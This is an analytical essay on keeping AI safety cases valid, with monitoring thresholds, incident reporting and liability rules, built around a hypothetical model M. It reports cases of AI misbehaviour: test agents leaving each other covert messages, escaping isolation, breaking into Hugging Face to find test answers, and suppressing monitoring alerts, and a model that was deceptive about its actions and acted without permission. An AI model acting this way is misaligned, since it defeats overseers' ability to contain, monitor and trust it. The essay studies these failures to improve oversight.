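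In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on draft global rules for automated driving that would require manufacturers to produce a safety case and let authorities audit how they manage safety. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations must approve the draft before countries can apply it.

Testing alone can't show that automated cars are safe either. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. This follows from the same 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

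But a vehicle regulator has two advantages. Parliament has chosen a standard, the careful and competent driver, which officials can compare with decades of accident records. Minor crashes are also common enough to measure within months, so the regulator can find out fairly soon whether a company's argument was wrong. M's regulator would have no such baseline for chemical attacks, and the first clear sign of a mistake could be an attack.

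## Keeping the case true through training, release and incidents

If a regulator accepts M's safety case, it does so only for version 3 of M, with web search and a chemistry filter, sold online for 12 months. The developer will probably want to change M before the year is over, and attackers will find new methods. Either can make a claim in the safety case false, even if the document hasn't changed.

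### What makes a safety case expire

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the safety case for not justifying how long its argument would hold. Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, any model the company developed before the next regular tests would lack the dangerous capability too. But the argument depends partly on the model's limited awareness of its situation, and developers try to improve that awareness because it makes their products more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what behaviour would make it invalid.

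They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees, or whether the model came with tools and long-term memory. A developer that leaves such details open will not know when it is deploying the model in ways its safety case doesn't cover.

For M, the main kinds of change would affect different claims.

| Change | Claims to check first | What the developer would do |
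|---|---|---|
| New model version | How much help M can give, and how often the filter fails | Repeat the chemistry tests and attack the filter again |
| New tool | Which harms M could cause | Redo the hazard analysis before letting M order laboratory supplies |
| Wider access | How many customers will plan an attack | Make a new estimate before offering M free of charge |
| Better attack method | How often the filter fails, and whether attackers share methods | Try the method on the live filter |
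| Incident | The claim it contradicts, and any claim with the same assumption | Restrict the service while looking for the cause |

The developer can find the affected claims quickly if it prepares for this when it writes the case:

1. Beside each claim, list what the evidence depends on, such as the model version, the tools, the safeguards and the type of customer.
2. When something on the list changes, mark every claim that depends on it as unsupported.
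3. For each marked claim, either get new evidence or write down why the old evidence still applies.
4. Follow the argument upwards. If a claim still lacks support, so do the claims that rest on it, possibly including the top-level claim.

The developer can finish this work before a planned change, but it may get no warning of a new jailbreak. It should therefore decide in advance how it will restrict M while it investigates.

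A fixed review date is a useful backstop. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reconsider the EU Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second commitment matters more, because OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra within a month of launching it.

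### Measures that show when a claim has failed

In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and co-authors proposed "dynamic" safety cases for frontier AI, which developers would update throughout a system's life with some help from software. In this method, taken from automated driving, the developer writes the argument in a form that software can check and attaches **safety performance indicators** to its claims. An indicator is a measure with a threshold chosen in advance. If the threshold is breached, a particular claim has failed or lost its support. For example, the number of prompts that M's filter blocks each week becomes an indicator only once somebody has decided which number would contradict which claim.

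Lee and colleagues build on this idea. They propose software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, and a registry that keeps every validated version so a reviewer can trace what changed.

M's safety case assumes that no more than 200 customers a year will seriously try to get help with a chemical attack. The developer can't test this before release, but afterwards its staff can review suspicious conversations and count the customers making serious attempts. To find out how many the staff miss, the developer pays testers to stage 100 attempts, and the staff catch 80. At that rate, if 200 customers made serious attempts in a year, the staff would catch about 160, or 40 a quarter.

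The developer might prefer to raise the alarm only when the count passes 50. If the true number were exactly 200 a year, chance alone would push the count past 50 in only about 1 in 20 quarters, so false alarms would be rare. But the staff could then catch 45 attackers every quarter, which suggests that the claim is false, and nobody would have to act.

Since the developer has the burden of proof, it should set the threshold at the point where the evidence stops supporting the claim. If 200 or more attackers were trying each year, there would be less than a 5% chance of the staff catching fewer than 30 in a quarter. A count below 30 therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence, and a count of 30 or more should trigger a review.

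Suppose the staff catch 100 attackers in the second quarter. Allowing for those they missed, about 125 tried, a rate of 500 a year. With 500 attackers instead of 200, the filter must let through no more than 1 in 10,000 of them, down from 1 in 4,000. At 20 attempts each, it must fail on no more than about 1 attempt in 200,000. Supporting the new claim takes 600,000 test attempts without a failure, up from 240,000 for the original. Until the developer has that evidence, it could restrict M to customers whose identity it has checked.

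The count's accuracy depends on how well staff can spot attackers. Real attackers may hide their intentions better than the testers did, so a falling count is not always a good sign.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rule of this kind for OpenAI's own research. When monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue.

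### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had turned off some of its customer safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and it relied on isolation to prevent harm. When OpenAI disclosed what had happened, it still described the setting as a "highly isolated environment", according to Transformer's *AI’s warning shot has arrived*. As a safety claim, this would mean that agents taking the test could not reach the internet, and that agents working separately could not reach each other.

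OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the same kind of isolation had already failed during training. An agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests.

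By 8 July agents had found new ways around the restrictions, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Under the procedure above, the discovery in May would have left the isolation claim unsupported, and OpenAI would have had to stop the affected work until it had new evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. The public knows about these warnings mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

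Performance indicators might have helped before the tests began. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission. A limit on either behaviour could have stopped the run. However, OpenAI found these trends with a monitor it had improved after the incident, so its earlier monitoring might have missed them.

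The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better isolation would therefore fix only part of the problem.

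OpenAI also had no adequate second defence if isolation failed. It had concentrated its monitoring on models that staff were using and on major training runs, which it considered riskiest, and its monitors for misaligned behaviour were off during these tests. Its written policy also mostly emphasised release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, but only Critical models also needed them during development.

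After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and strengthened isolation, so that breaking into one part of its systems should not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for its results) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

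### How much the replay proves

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

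The replay shows that the new system can detect an attack that OpenAI had already studied for months. It is weaker evidence about a new kind of escape, which might look quite different. M's developer could get an equally good result by testing its filter on last year's jailbreaks.

Better evidence comes from a real escape on 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The incident supports a claim that OpenAI can detect an escape quickly, but contradicts any claim that its improved isolation would prevent one.

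One fast detection doesn't show how many escapes the system misses. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity its first detectors classify as harmless to a more thorough reviewer. OpenAI can use any problems found in this sample to estimate how many the first detectors missed in the rest. That estimate would be a good performance indicator, although it can't count misbehaviour that both stages miss.

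### Safety cases before training

On 29 September, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases for training runs. The guidelines partly answer the criticism that AI safety cases begin too late, but they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude later use of the model by staff or customers. The Indian Express describes their three main parts.

For alignment, developers would check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that cheat. They would track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on it might learn to hide its intentions.

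To test containment, developers would use versions of the model saved during training to attack the systems meant to contain it. They would repeat these attacks as training continues, and also attack any service the model might reach.

A live monitoring system would alert staff and automatically pause a run before it led to harm. Developers would store tamper-proof records of agents' actions so that an agent could not hide what it had done.

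thezvi also lists management measures, including written dissents before a run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks the list would be a great improvement but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked escape still contradicts a claim that the model won't try to escape.

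OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A developer could follow all these guidelines and still not know how likely a serious escape is. To turn the guidelines into a safety case, the developer would need to state an acceptable level of risk and argue that the measures keep the risk below that level.

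OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach beyond training. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Staff can later give a model access to the internet, internal messages and code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well.

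M's developer would need a separate claim for each of these stages. Evidence that M cannot escape a sealed test environment is of little use once employees have connected it to their email.

OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must still decide to give that order. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient, so it is unclear whether a model could advance without review by either group.

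### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled after internal tests. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

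OpenAI tested a small update to GPT-6 Astra and found that the older evidence did not carry over. Without that test, the update's safety case could easily have been misleading, because Astra had improved on its predecessor's alignment results and OpenAI might have assumed that the update would do at least as well.

Safety evidence changed a release here, but the decision was easier than some future ones will be. Sam Altman called it part of the normal course of business and said users would not have liked the model. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a strong product to sell, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. The decision would be harder if the safety case failed for a model that customers wanted and competitors could already match.

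### Reporting an incident and revising the case

California, New York and the EU require developers to report certain incidents, but with different triggers and deadlines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the term "critical safety incident". In California, the term includes death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

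| Where | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU, under the Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
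| EU, under the Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines start when a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report. In California, since no deaths or injuries followed, OpenAI would probably have to report only if the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deadlines that start at discovery also do little about weak monitoring, because a developer that takes longer to notice an incident can report it later.

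Some of the most useful warnings fall outside these duties. The messages that agents left in May harmed nobody, but they showed that isolation had failed. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, published with six initial reports. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control.

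A developer should use each incident report to find the claims it needs to revise. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have to withdraw the claim that its tests were isolated and check every other test on the same systems. It would need to re-examine test scores, because agents that share answers can score higher than any of them could alone. It would also have to revise any estimate of how quickly it can stop an attack, since eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert.

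## Who answers when a safety claim is false

Suppose four months after M's release, a researcher finds that its chemistry filter fails on 1 in 100 attempts written in Thai, a language the red team had not tested. The developer had told regulators and the public that the filter fails on at most 1 attempt in 80,000. Somebody in the company approved that figure. Whether the company faces a penalty depends largely on what its staff knew and how carefully they checked.

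### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Each company must divide the work into four responsibilities and describe the division in its framework. M's developer might divide the work as follows.

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What they would do about the filter claim |
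|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Question the claim and the decision to release M |
| Risk ownership | The head of product | Answer for the claim and make sure that staff fix the filter |
| Risk support and monitoring | The chief risk officer | Challenge the assumptions and track how often the filter fails |
| Risk assurance | The head of internal audit | Tell the board whether the other checks work |

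Under the Code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring can't also run the business activities that create the risk. Otherwise the head of product could both set M's launch date and decide whether the filter had passed.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these duties and gives companies a checklist for dividing responsibilities. It considers the commitment's purpose as well as its wording, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. A company that appointed a chief risk officer but denied her the test results would defeat that purpose. It would also break a separate promise in Commitment 8 to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

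Commitment 8 doesn't require anyone to sign the safety claim, but a signature would be useful. Each organisation behind the Nimrod safety case could assume that another had checked it. M's head of product could sign a statement that the evidence supports the 1-in-80,000 figure, and the chief risk officer could separately sign her agreement or record her objections.

The board can't read every test log, but it needs more than a statement that M passed. It should see the exact claim, the weakest assumption behind it, any unanswered objections and the remaining risk. A one-page note explaining that the tests included 3,000 attempts, all in English, and that the claim required 240,000 would have given M's board a good reason to delay the release.

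### What regulators must prove

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

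A developer needs to meet both conditions, so honesty alone is not enough. M's executives may have sincerely believed the 1-in-80,000 figure, but they would struggle to show that it was reasonable, because 3,000 failed attempts support a limit of only about 1 in 1,000. If they had said only that all 3,000 attempts in English had failed, that statement would have remained true after the discovery in Thai. It could still be misleading if they knew about the weakness in other languages and left it out.

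From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. The EU's AI Act instead lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties.

| Law | What the authority must prove | Is an honest but wrong claim punished? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The statement was materially false or misleading | Only if it was unreasonable | $1 million per violation |
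| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Only if it was unreasonable | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The provider broke a duty, or gave a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, at least through negligence | Only if the provider was careless | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts.

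Suppose M's developer has yearly revenue of $2 billion. The maximum fine for one false statement would be $1 million in California and $60 million in the EU. A corrective order that comes with a fine may cost the developer more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of EU enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. He thinks companies have more to fear from having to stop using a system until they can prove that it complies than from a fine.

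Regulators can often avoid the hard question of whether a model is safe. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident. If M's framework had promised testing in ten languages, California could compare the promise with the test log. Even these cases can be contentious. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed the claim.

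The EU's rule on misleading answers is useful for similar reasons. If the Commission formally asks which languages the red team tried and the developer carelessly gives the misleading answer "all major languages", the Commission can fine the developer for that answer without having to show that M helped anyone make a weapon.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims and accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

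The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and broke its internal policies.

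The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society. This claim concerns what OpenAI did, so it could succeed even if all the company's public statements were accurate.

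The complaint's title page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other laws. But the Unfair Competition Law suits these facts better, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk covers only catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack killed nobody. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state normally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so an honest mistake is a weaker defence than under SB 53.

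California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each person who received a misleading assurance, a million recipients could in theory bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. The order to change its practices may matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

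The two sides also disagree about the investigation. In late September, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state now says it received mostly public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions.

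OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

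No court has ruled on any of this. The claim about deception will probably depend on exactly what OpenAI said before July. A court could find a promise that staff monitor every test to be false, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague for that. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

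### How contrary evidence reaches a regulator

Suppose one of M's testers had found the weakness in Thai before release, and a manager had left it out of the report. A regulator reading the safety case would have no reason to ask about it. The regulator would learn of it soonest if the tester came forward.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The tester would probably qualify. A salesperson who overheard the conversation might not, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law.

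A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the person who made the report every month, and normally inform its officers and directors every quarter. M's board could therefore learn about the weakness even if the manager wanted to hide it.

If the company punishes the tester, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have punished her even without the report. This shift matters because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

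The EU's AI Office has a whistleblower tool for people, including contractors, who work with a provider of general-purpose models. They can report in any EU language without giving their names, and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions. EU whistleblower law also protects people whose reports turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true.

The other EU channels are narrower. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider, but must identify themselves and give reasons. Members of the public can use a general complaints tool, but Help Net Security reports that the tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55. The outside researcher who discovered M's weakness works neither for the developer nor for one of its business customers, so none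 of the three channels would clearly fit. She could still write to the AI Office, but a dedicated channel for outside researchers would be better.

### When an injured person sues

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use online. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

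Suppose M reaches the market in 2027, an attacker gets past the filter in Thai, and the resulting chemical attack injures a woman in Lyon. She must prove that M was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. The developer has almost all the evidence about M, so the directive gives her some help:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as records from the attacker's computer.
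2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, such as the red team's report. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer doesn't disclose that evidence, the court presumes that M was defective.
4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

Withholding the report doesn't make the developer lose automatically, because the injured person still has to prove that the defect in M caused her injury. But if the technology makes proof excessively difficult for her, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. The attacker's guilt doesn't reduce the developer's liability to her.

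The developer can't defend itself by saying it honestly believed the filter worked. In most countries it may escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to prove here, since the red team only had to try another language to find it.

The directive has gaps that matter for cyberattacks. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, injury and damage to private property. If M helped someone shut down a city's water pumps, a resident who became ill could sue, but the water company couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its pumps. A court also can't make a developer disclose evidence that doesn't exist, which gives it a reason not to keep records.

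### Do penalties encourage honesty or silence?

Supporters of heavier liability want developers to bear more of the cost of a risky release. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe. Compensation for an actual catastrophe could exceed what the company is able to pay, so the threat of it would not be enough of a deterrent.

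If companies must answer for false safety claims, they may claim less and write less down. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. But if the state could never use a company's own admissions, a company could escape responsibility for wrongdoing by admitting it publicly.

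Some proposals would offer legal protection to companies that accept outside checks. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers with an approved certificate a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. The final law is weaker and only lets courts take an audit into account. Legal protection encourages companies to accept audits, but also to choose the least demanding auditor.

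M's developer is a useful example for comparing these approaches. Before release, it considers testing the filter in other languages. It thinks there is a 20% chance of finding a serious weakness, which would cost $10 million to fix, mostly in delay. Excluding the price of the tests, the expected cost of testing is 20% × $10 million, or $2 million. If the developer doesn't test and the weakness exists, a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering it. The developer will also claim that the filter works in every language.

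| Rule | Expected penalty without testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million, but only if the developer knew of the weakness | $0 | Don't test |
| $1 million for a careless claim | $0.1 million | Don't test |
| $60 million for a careless claim | $6 million | Test |
| The same, but a developer that followed its own policy is protected | $0 | Don't test |
| The same, but protection requires an audit of the evidence for the claim | $6 million | Test |

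The figures are invented, and a real developer would also care about its reputation and about not contributing to deaths. But the example shows that a large penalty can fail if it applies only to dangers the developer knows about, because the developer can avoid the penalty by not looking for them. It also shows that protection for audited companies does no harm if the auditor examines the evidence for the claim, since M's developer couldn't pass that audit without testing other languages.

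The developer can also avoid penalties for false statements by no longer claiming that the filter works in every language and promising only "extensive testing". To prevent this, the law would have to require a specific claim, such as a maximum failure rate for all the languages in which the developer offers M.

Legislators could also reduce penalties for developers that report their own mistakes quickly. Similarly, American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation of aviation rules if they report it within ten days. If M's developer discovered the weakness in Thai after release, it could get a lower penalty by telling the regulator at once and restricting M. It should lose that benefit if it kept advertising the 1-in-80,000 figure after learning it was wrong.
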